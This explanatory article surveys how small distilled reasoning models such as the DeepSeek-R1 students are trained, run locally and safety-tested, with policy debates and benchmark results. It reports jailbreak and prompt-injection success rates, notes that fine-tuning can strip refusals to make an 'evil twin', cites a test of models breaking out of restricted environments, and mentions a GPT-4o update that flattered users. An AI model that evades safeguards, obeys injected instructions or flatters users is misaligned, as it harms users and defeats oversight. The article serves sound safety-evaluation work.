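# Safety testing of small distilled reasoning models that run on local hardware

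## How small reasoning models are made, run and tested

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, determine which token comes next. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The strongest reasoning models are far too large for ordinary hardware, so developers also make small ones, often by distillation. In distillation, they train a compact model, the student, on text produced by a much larger model, the teacher. If the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on a single machine and alter it. Safety testing examines how such a model responds to harmful, risky or sensitive requests.

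In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 together with six smaller models distilled from it. R1, the teacher, has 671 billion parameters, and the students have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. In its release note, DeepSeek put R1 under the permissive MIT licence and allowed others to train models on its outputs. The students are no longer new, but DeepSeek described their training in some detail and safety researchers quickly began studying them, so they are the running example here.

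### Distillation step by step

It matters for safety at what point in the teacher's training the developer took samples from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training. The team first fine-tuned a pretrained model on a few thousand example traces. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Fixed rules set the reward, chiefly according to whether the answer to a mathematics or coding problem was right. The third stage was fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. The team rewarded safe answers only in the last stage, a second round of reinforcement learning. That reward came from a separate model, which the team had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The team used it only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

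The students learned from the same 800,000 samples. To collect the reasoning samples, the team took the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) from the first reinforcement-learning stage, generated several responses to each of a large set of problems, and kept only the correct ones. The team used rules to check the responses to many problems, and for others it had DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, compare the response with a reference answer. It also removed responses that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 more samples, on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the full set, and the average sample is 5,355 tokens long.

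Then comes the fine-tuning of the student. Given a prompt $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the student with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta$ to each next token, and training adjusts $\theta$ so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training makes the student more likely to write, token by token, what the teacher wrote, including both the reasoning trace and the answer. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this sort of distillation needs only the teacher's text, not its internal probabilities. Anyone who can collect a teacher's outputs can therefore do it. DeepSeek's team trained each student on two or three passes through the data. It ran no reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that this would improve them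 further, and left that step to other researchers.

Distillation is popular because it works. Guo and colleagues report that their 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model solved 28.9 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, a far larger chat model of the time. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher, and it solved 47.0 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model of the same size.

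The recipe gives some reason to expect that a student will be less cautious than its teacher, though it doesn't show that this happens. The filters that the team describes select for correct and legible text, and none of them screens for harm. The checkpoint that wrote the reasoning samples also had not yet gone through the stage with the safety reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, puts the training stages in the same order. In their appendix on distillation, Guo and colleagues describe the samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", which suggests the finished model, but they refer the reader back to the section that names the earlier checkpoint, so that checkpoint is the more likely source. The 200,000 general samples may contain some refusals, although the paper lists none among their contents.

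A newer variant changes where the training text comes from. A student that has studied only the teacher's text runs into trouble when it writes for itself, since an early slip takes it into territory that the teacher's examples never covered. In on-policy distillation the student writes the response and the teacher scores it, token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older method to watching a grandmaster play, and the newer one to having a coach grade each of one's own moves. The usual score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's on text that the student wrote:

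$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

It is zero when the two models behave identically. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using both methods in turn on the team's small models, first fine-tuning them on the teachers' outputs and then training them on-policy against a teacher of 32 or 235 billion parameters. On-policy distillation is attractive partly because it takes less computing time. In Qwen team figures that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, it took 1,800 hours of processor time and reached 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6 per cent. Fu, Huang and colleagues see the same or closely related methods in public reports on two more recent models, MiMo-V2-Flash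 and GLM-5.

On-policy training brings the student's behavior closer to the teacher's, but only on the prompts the developer includes. If these are all mathematics problems, the teacher never grades the student's answer to a request for help making a weapon. The choice of prompts may therefore matter as much for safety as the training method.

### What the students started from

A student's behavior also depends partly on the weights it had before distillation, which vary more across the R1 family than they appear to. A pretrained model, or base model, has only learned to continue text, much of it from the web, and has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or decline a request. An instruction-tuned model, often labeled "Instruct", has been trained further as a chat assistant, which normally includes safety training.

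Published accounts disagree about whether DeepSeek started from pretrained or Instruct models. In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues list five pretrained models and one Instruct model. The model card, the descriptive page that accompanies a download, gives the same list, and its licence notes name "Llama3.1-8B-Base" as the starting model for the 8-billion-parameter student. However, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, name the Instruct version as the base of all six. NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the 8-billion-parameter student, also gives the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 as its base. The table follows DeepSeek because it trained the models and its two documents agree.

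| Student | Starting model according to DeepSeek | Kind of starting model | "Before distillation" model in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pretrained, for mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pretrained, for mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | pretrained | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
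| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | pretrained | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | pretrained | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned, with safety training by Meta | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

The 14-billion-parameter student and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both started from the same pretrained weights. DeepSeek trained the student on its 800,000 samples, while Alibaba gave the Instruct model its chat training. If a tester finds the student less safe, the result doesn't show that distillation weakened Alibaba's safety training, because the student never had that training. It shows only that Alibaba's training produced the safer model. The Instruct model serves here as a matched baseline, meaning the ordinary chat model of the same family and size, and it is a useful one because a user might have downloaded it instead.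 The 70-billion-parameter student is the only one whose matched baseline is also its starting model, so it is the only one for which this comparison shows what distillation did to existing safety training.

However, a pretrained model may have picked up some of an assistant's habits from the web. Guo and colleagues observed that pages in their own base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The same is likely true of the data behind Qwen and Llama, and if so, even the five pretrained models had probably seen some refusals.

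### Running a model on local hardware

Whether a model fits on a given machine is mostly a matter of multiplication. The weights take up

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}.$$

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduces this to 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling factors that most 4-bit formats carry. The 70-billion-parameter student needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits, and the smallest student needs 3 and 0.75. R1 would need about 335 gigabytes even at 4 bits. We return later to whether the rounding also alters safety behaviour.

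Besides its weights, a running model needs memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so far. The cache can grow large in reasoning models because they write many tokens. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token. At 2 bytes a number, that is about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 8.6 gigabytes for a text of 32,768 tokens, the maximum length in DeepSeek's tests. Together with 16 gigabytes of 4-bit weights, the cache slightly exceeds the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card that many hobbyists use. A user would have to accept shorter traces or store the cache in a smaller format. DeepSeek's example command on the model card runs the 32-billion-parameter student at that same length and splits the model over two processors. Distillation can make the problem worse because, as *Learning from Partial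 Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) notes, it can lead students to copy their teachers' needlessly long traces.

As a rule of thumb, a 24-gigabyte card holds models of up to roughly 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, and an 80-gigabyte data-centre card holds models of up to somewhat more than 100 billion. Qwen3.5-9B, which Thinking Machines Lab adopted in June 2026 as the teacher in its published recipes, fits on either card even at 16 bits, where its weights take up 18 gigabytes. At 4 bits, the smaller card can also hold Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the students in the Qwen3 family. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it fast, but the machine still has to store all 30 billion.

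A model can be larger than the card's memory, however, if a program keeps most of the weights in the computer's main memory and moves them to the card as needed. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a post on a Japanese site about models for home use, reports that the developer Axel Labs has run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 748 billion parameters, on one RTX 4090 and a large amount of main memory. Large models can therefore also run on a single accelerator, but small ones fit entirely on the card and so run quickly on equipment that many people own.

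### What a hosted service can add

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface also interact with other software the company runs around it. Guo and colleagues describe the filter around R1 on DeepSeek's service. After each turn, a program checks the user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that lists eleven safety standards, covering matters from illegal activity to invented medical advice. The system may retract the answer, depending on DeepSeek-V3's assessment.

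DeepSeek's team put 1,120 risky questions to R1, half in Chinese and half in English, with and without the filter. The filter cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2 to 8.5 per cent, but raised the share of questions refused from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. When the team added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training, 85.9 per cent of answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3 per cent with it. The team also writes that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but its figures support this only with the filter, when 6.6 per cent of such answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9 per cent were unsafe, the second-worst result of the team's four categories.

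The download contains only the model, without a filter. Guo and colleagues attribute the weakness of open models under attack to the lack of a filter in local deployments, and they advise developers who build services on R1 to add one. They published the review prompt in full, so a local user could add one too. But users don't have to, and the reviewer in DeepSeek's design is a model of 671 billion parameters, so a home machine would have to use a smaller and perhaps less reliable model instead.

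Hosting a model makes other safeguards possible besides filters. A company that keeps logs can notice a customer who tries fifty phrasings of the same dangerous request, and can close the account. It can also withdraw a model. By June 2026 Thinking Machines Lab had retired two Qwen3 models from its training service, so customers could no longer use them there, but people who had already downloaded them still have their copies. If a tester finds a serious fault in an open-weight student, the developer can do little more than publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Hosts differ in how many of these measures they take, and DeepSeek's safety report covers only the filter.

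Local users can also change the model itself. The MIT licence permits this, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's safety protections. There are legitimate reasons to run small models locally. Thinking Machines Lab cites privacy and security among them, and a clinic or a law firm may want to ensure that no one else keeps logs of its use. But local use leaves safety dependent on the behaviour of the weights, without the other safeguards that a hosted service has.

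### What safety tests measure

Most tests of that behaviour start from a fixed list of harmful prompts. The refusal rate is the share of these that the model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share that draw a harmful answer, whether or not the tester has disguised the request. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model can also answer safely, for instance by explaining a risk without giving instructions. DeepSeek's team therefore sorted answers into unsafe, safe and rejected. On the direct questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 10.7 per cent of the time and refused 3.6 per cent. OpenAI's o1 refused half of them but had a similar unsafe rate, 9.0 per cent, so comparing refusal rates alone would exaggerate the difference in risk between the two models.

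Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Measuring it requires a separate list of harmless prompts. XSTest, one of the public benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used, contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues classify responses slightly differently, reporting a rejection rate, a harm rate and a "responsibility rate", which measures how often the model steers the user in a positive direction.

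When there are thousands of answers to grade, another language model usually decides which ones count as harmful. The tester gives the grading model the question, the answer and a set of criteria, and it returns a label. Guo and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o for this and found that it agreed with human graders on more than 95 per cent of a sample. For HarmBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, they first tried an older and smaller grading model, but replaced it because its results were unreliable.

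Results from the same benchmark show how much a safety score depends on what the grader reads and what counts as harm. Without the filter, R1 scored 58 per cent for safety on HarmBench when the grader saw only its answers, and 35 per cent when the grader also saw its reasoning traces, apparently because R1 often wrote things in the trace that it left out of the answer. The benchmark paper attributes much of the poor result to copyright violations, such as writing out song lyrics, which few people have in mind when they worry about unsafe models. Zhang and colleagues cite another test, by a team from Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, which reported a 100 per cent attack success rate against R1 on 50 HarmBench prompts. The two results may well rest on different prompts and attacks. An attack success rate means little without details of the prompts, the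 attack and the grader.

Tests also differ in what they measure. Some measure capability, which is whether the model can solve the problem, write the exploit or name the reagent at all. For dangerous skills, the tester has to get the model to make a real attempt, since a refusal doesn't show what it could have done. Other tests measure what the model does when someone asks without using tricks, or what it does under attack, when someone works to get the harmful answer out of it.

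A model's result on one of these tests is a poor guide to its result on another. When asked directly, R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers 25.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 22.0 per cent. With jailbreaks, the rates were 85.9 and 30.4 per cent, a gap that direct questions alone would not have revealed. Part of that gap may come from outside the model, because Guo and colleagues tested their competitors' models as hosted services, with whatever filters those companies run.

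Some safety benchmarks combine different kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark in which the model identifies risky content in multiple-choice questions in one part and responds directly to risky questions in another. The first part is closer to a test of knowledge, since a model may recognise a discriminatory statement and still write one on request.

Guo and colleagues published results for their six distilled models on five capability benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The paper's safety report covers R1 and DeepSeek-V3 but gives no figures for the distilled models.

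## Four views on how much testing these models need

Whether DeepSeek should have published safety results for its distilled models depends on what one expects a safety test to achieve. Some researchers want developers to test every distilled release. Several developers prefer to match testing to a model's capability, which would mean little testing for small models. Security researchers tend to care about what an attacker could turn the model into and about the finished system that people build around it. Others want tests developed in the country and language where people will use the model. Few people hold only one of these views, and OpenAI appears below under two of them.

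### Test every release

The argument for testing each distilled model runs as follows:

1. Training a model to reason can change how it handles harmful or sensitive requests, and tests of mathematics or coding do not reveal the change.
2. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.
3. A check before release costs little compared with a fault that the developer cannot repair afterwards.
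4. Therefore a developer should test each distilled model for safety before releasing it, and publish the results.

In their academic audit *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with matched baselines and found that the reasoning models often behaved worse. They conclude that developers should treat converting a chat model into a reasoning model as "an alignment-sensitive procedure, not merely as a capability upgrade".

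Kini and colleagues ask for two additions to every release. The first is a compact set of tests, run on both the reasoning model and its matched baseline, that would cover safety, toxicity, stereotyping, privacy, moral judgment and unfamiliar material, such as questions about events after the training data ends. The second is a measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models on prompts where safety is at stake. Drift can only serve as a warning, because a reasoning model that had become more careful than its baseline would also show a large divergence. Kini and colleagues call their drift analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

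Their argument is about chat models that may lose their safety training, so it needs some adjustment for the R1 students. According to DeepSeek, five of the six had never had any. The worry for those five is that they may have learned too little caution from the teacher's samples, which seems at least as good a reason to test them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point about recall with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more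 because release is irreversible.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hidden heritage problem". People who download a distilled model often cannot tell whether its refusal behavior came from its own developer or from another model whose outputs were used to train it. The paper proposes a standard safety card for each release, listing the models that shaped it, the source of its safety training and its behavior in tests. Such a card would have settled the disagreement over whether DeepSeek started from pretrained or Instruct models.

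Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a narrower version of this demand in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They want developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. Distillation changes at least the first two. However, their framework covers only models near the frontier, because they do not want to burden the rest of the open ecosystem.

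The main difficulty with testing every release is the burden, because the rule would also apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes one of the distilled R1 models over a weekend and uploads the result.

### Test in proportion to capability

The alternative is to ask what a model adds to the harm that people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this its marginal risk. If $R(S)$ is the risk of some harm when attackers have a set of tools $S$, such as web search and closed models, then the marginal risk of a new model $m$ is

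$$\Delta R(m) = R(S \cup \{m\}) - R(S).$$

A model that repeats what an encyclopaedia already contains adds almost nothing, even if the information is dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes existing defences. The assessor then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When the team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, it found six of them incomplete. It concluded that those six could not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

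The team also worked through two cases, one of which was automated searches for software vulnerabilities. In February 2024 it judged the marginal risk of these searches low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. This judgment assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its coming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

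The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, where the team found considerable marginal risk. Open image models let non-experts produce such pictures of specific people, and many of the models run on a phone or a laptop. Small size made this problem worse, because it left no realistic way to stop the models from spreading. Marginal risk is therefore not the same thing as model size, and the argument for testing small language models lightly needs further premises:

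1. Safety tests are worth their cost when they help to prevent harm that would not otherwise occur.
2. For the gravest harms, what a model adds depends mainly on whether it can do things that existing tools cannot.
3. A small student can rarely do more than its teacher or other large models that people can already use.
4. Therefore tests of the stronger models tell us most of what we need to know, and the student needs only a light check unless it turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

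OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one it has found to be below its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches this threshold when it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat.

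The rule covers only severe harm, which OpenAI's framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms separately, so the rule does not excuse a developer from testing for privacy leaks or stereotyping. The rule also covers only students of teachers below the threshold, so it would not cover a student of a system like Astra. Axios reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework.

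Google takes a similar view on Gemma 3, a family of open models built to run on a single accelerator. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google describes "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities" and says that thorough tests of stronger models often inform its assessment of weaker ones. It still specifically tested whether Gemma 3 could help people create harmful substances, because the model had improved at science and mathematics, and it reported a low level of risk. Google (2024) had earlier urged a US agency to help calibrate testing to the risks of each open model.

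Proportionate testing can also mean stricter testing. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) says the company held the first Gemma models to a higher standard than its own closed models because fewer safeguards were available for open ones. Tse and colleagues come closer to a general exemption for small models, arguing that releases well below the frontier warrant only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the community.

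Much of the industry also opposes new legal restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions on open models. The signatories defend distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, but they write about open weights in general. They also count rigorous evaluation and red-teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave) among the advantages of openness, so the letter is better evidence that they oppose regulation than that they oppose testing.

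The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) pointed out a weakness in this approach: small increases can add up. If each new release raised some risk by 1 per cent over its previous level, seventy releases would double it, though none would have looked alarming when it came out. This matters particularly for distilled models because they are cheap to make and numerous.

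Another problem is that the baseline shifts, because once a careless developer has released a dangerous model, the next such model adds less risk. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in that case, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the other developer. Without such conditions, each dangerous release would lower the safety standard for the next.

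### Test the worst case and the finished system

A student model might refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests in testing, but someone who wants harmful answers can download the weights, fine-tune the refusals away and run the modified model without a filter. The 95 per cent figure doesn't apply to that modified model. On this view, a tester should find out what a determined person could get from the model after changing it, and what the model does once somebody has built it into a working system.

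Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) state the position most bluntly in *Illusory Safety*, for which they worked with models including the 70-billion-parameter R1 student. They argue that anyone considering a release should assume that a model open to fine-tuning is already "the most dangerous possible version" of itself, which they call its "evil twin". They want developers to test models before and after safety training, to attack them with fine-tuning as well as jailbreaks, and to assess the risk as though the model would help with any request as fully as it could.

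Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can at best make tampering laborious.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can download without needing the skill to alter it themselves. Tse and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest models, which limits who can misuse them. That reassurance doesn't apply to a small distilled model, because a skilled developer can fine-tune it on one machine.

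OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning. Its framework tells testers to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and to fine-tune it first if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI also assessed how well gpt-oss resisted tampering before releasing it in August 2025. But it regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues are more optimistic and say simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds. OpenAI's view is safer, because a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may have used too weak an attack.

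The finished system also matters, because the same weights can be harmless in a translation tool and risky in an agent with access to a company's files. Tse and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer removed some hazardous material from the training data. The model can still use that material if a search tool supplies it. As Google told the US agency, the original developer cannot verify how others will use an open model, so some of the testing has to fall to the people who build applications. Kapoor and colleagues note that there are no established norms for dividing this responsibility, and they ask developers to disclose which precautions they leave to others. When a hobbyist runs a student model at home, there may be nobody between the developer and the user to take those precautions.

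Worst-case testing is less useful for people who mean no harm. A clinic that runs an unmodified student model needs to know whether it gives reckless advice or discloses a patient's details, and the clinic can't learn that from tests on a modified "evil twin". Taken to its limit, the argument for worst-case testing would also make refusal rates irrelevant and leave only capability worth measuring. OpenAI already measures capability on modified models when it assesses severe harm. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower threshold for concern when a model's weights are open.

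### Test in the country and language of use

Governments increasingly want a say in these matters. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing demand among countries for control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders. That demand does not in itself show that local tests are necessary, but there is an argument that they are:

1. What counts as harm depends partly on local law, custom and circumstances.
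2. A model may behave differently in different languages.
3. The common public tests are mostly in English and reflect their makers' idea of harm.
4. Therefore each country or language community should build tests of its own for the models its people use.

Kapoor and colleagues support the first premise. They object that a closed model's developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, and they think the decision should take account of the people affected and the setting. Open weights help because others can adapt the model to different norms. The paper defends the freedom to adapt models rather than local testing, but anyone who adapts a model to local norms needs a way to check that it follows them.

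The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI makes the acceptable level of risk depend on how well a society can withstand the harm, for example through digital literacy or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. By that reasoning, the same model could be safe enough for one country and too risky for another, so no single test result could establish whether it is safe enough for both.

Zhang and colleagues put the idea into practice when they tested the R1 family on CHiSafetyBench. HarmBench and XSTest, by contrast, are in English.

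The weak point is who writes the local test. Kapoor and colleagues' objection to unilateral control applies to a government as much as to a company, and an official benchmark could rate a model as safe because it refuses to discuss a banned political subject. Separate tests also make it harder to compare models across countries, and small language communities may not be able to afford good tests.

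### Where the views are compatible

Some of this disagreement arises because Kini and colleagues want to know how a model treats an ordinary user, while Murphy and colleagues want to know how much an attacker could get from it. A developer could test for both by running a compact set of tests on each student and its matched baseline, in the languages of the intended users, and reserving expensive fine-tuning attacks for students whose capability scores are concerning. The application's builder would then test the finished product.

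The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework already combines re-testing after changes, lighter requirements for models below the frontier, worst-case analysis and attention to the setting. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which how openly a model is released depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Even a tiered system requires some testing of every model, because a developer has to measure a student model's capability before assigning it to a tier.

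The views conflict over what should happen to a small student that nobody has tested. Kini and colleagues propose that its developer should not release it without safety results. OpenAI's rule would ordinarily allow the release if the teacher had fallen below the threshold, at least with respect to severe harm. The views also conflict over how to spend a limited budget, because money spent measuring refusals is largely wasted if the users of most concern will remove them.

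### The factual questions

The right policy depends partly on values, such as how much inconvenience to developers a given reduction in risk is worth. But the four views also rest on different assumptions about five matters of fact.

- Does safety behaviour survive distillation? If students reliably kept their teacher's caution, or matched the ordinary chat model of the same size, a developer could rely on tests of those models and the case for testing every release would lose its main premise.
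- Can a reader trust the reasoning traces? If they show how a model reaches its answers, the operator of a finished system can watch them for signs of trouble, which would make up for some gaps in earlier testing. The traces may also contain harmful text in their own right, and Kini and colleagues graded only final answers.
- Do test results hold on a user's own machine? OpenAI's rule treats quantized models in the same way as distilled ones. If quantization or local settings change how often a model refuses, then even a developer who tests every release has not tested what many people run.
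- Can a small model do serious harm? Light testing is easiest to defend if it cannot, or if other tools already make the same harm just as easy. Murphy and colleagues called the evidence on harm from AI models in general mixed in February 2025, and expected that to change as the models improved.
- Do developers already test enough, including in the languages their users speak? If they do, a new duty would mostly add paperwork. Chae and colleagues, who examined 500 model cards, found that many safety sections offered only general warnings.

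## Does a distilled model behave as safely as its teacher and its starting model?

A distilled model often behaves less safely than its teacher and its starting model, but the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on which model it is compared with. Comparing it with its teacher shows whether tests of the teacher could have predicted its behaviour. Comparing it with its starting model shows what distillation changed. For users, the more practical comparison is with the matched baseline, which shows whether they would have been safer with the ordinary chat model of the same size. Researchers have mostly tested the distilled R1 models from January 2025 and a few other models from that year, so the evidence concerns those models rather than today's.

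### One student, two comparators

The 70-billion-parameter R1 student is the simplest case because its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is also its matched baseline. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the student, Llama 3.3 and R1 on the same four sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the grader. The first set, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts about risks named in government regulations and company policies. The second asks for help with 377 cyberattack techniques. The third has 500 prompts designed to get a model that can run code to do something malicious, such as breaking out of its restricted environment. The fourth consists of 200 phishing conversations with a simulated victim, and the model passes only if it never attempts the deception.

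| Safe responses (per cent) | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Cyberattack requests | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3, its starting model, on all four. Compared with R1, its teacher, it was less safe on two, tied on phishing, and three times as likely to respond safely to a cyberattack request. It was still somewhat more willing to help with cyberattacks than Llama, so Llama's score would have overestimated its safety on those requests and R1's would have underestimated it.

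Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. If two models respond safely to shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For the cyberattack requests, this comes to 3.1 percentage points between the student and Llama 3.3, so a gap of 4.8 points is weak evidence. The gap of 14.9 points between the student and R1 is about six standard errors. The student's losses against Llama on AirBench and the code-interpreter test are also far too large to be noise, while its 6.4-point deficit against R1 on the latter is borderline. (The formula treats the two sets of responses as independent. Because the models answered the same prompts, it is only a rough guide.)

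An overall score can also obscure safety gains in individual categories. On AirBench, Llama 3.3 was more than 20 points safer than the student in categories such as security risks, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the distilled model resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 3.3, its starting model, but resisted prompt injection less well. Jailbreaks succeeded 82.1 per cent of the time against Llama, 74.6 per cent against the distilled model and 73.9 per cent against R1, its teacher. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the model's input to override its task, succeeded 25.1 per cent of the time against Llama, 39.0 per cent against the distilled model and 40.2 per cent against R1. The distilled model's results were close to its teacher's for both kinds of attack. The jailbreak results contradict the paper's conclusion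 that the distilled model did worse than the original "in all the safety tests".

The student also did not make up for its unsafe answers by being more helpful with harmless questions. It fully answered 94.8 per cent of 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, while Llama 3.3 answered 96.8 per cent, a difference of five prompts.

### Students that had safety training to lose

When a student is less safe than its starting model, the word "erosion" fits only if the starting model had safety training. Llama 3.3 did, as did the starting models of many students from other developers. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared four such students with their starting chat models, using direct harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

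| Student | Starting model | Direct requests refused, before → after (per cent) | Jailbreaks refused, before → after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.2 → 37.3 | 10.7 → 12.5 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0 → 46.0 | 13.3 → 5.8 |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0 → 49.4 | 13.3 → 4.9 |
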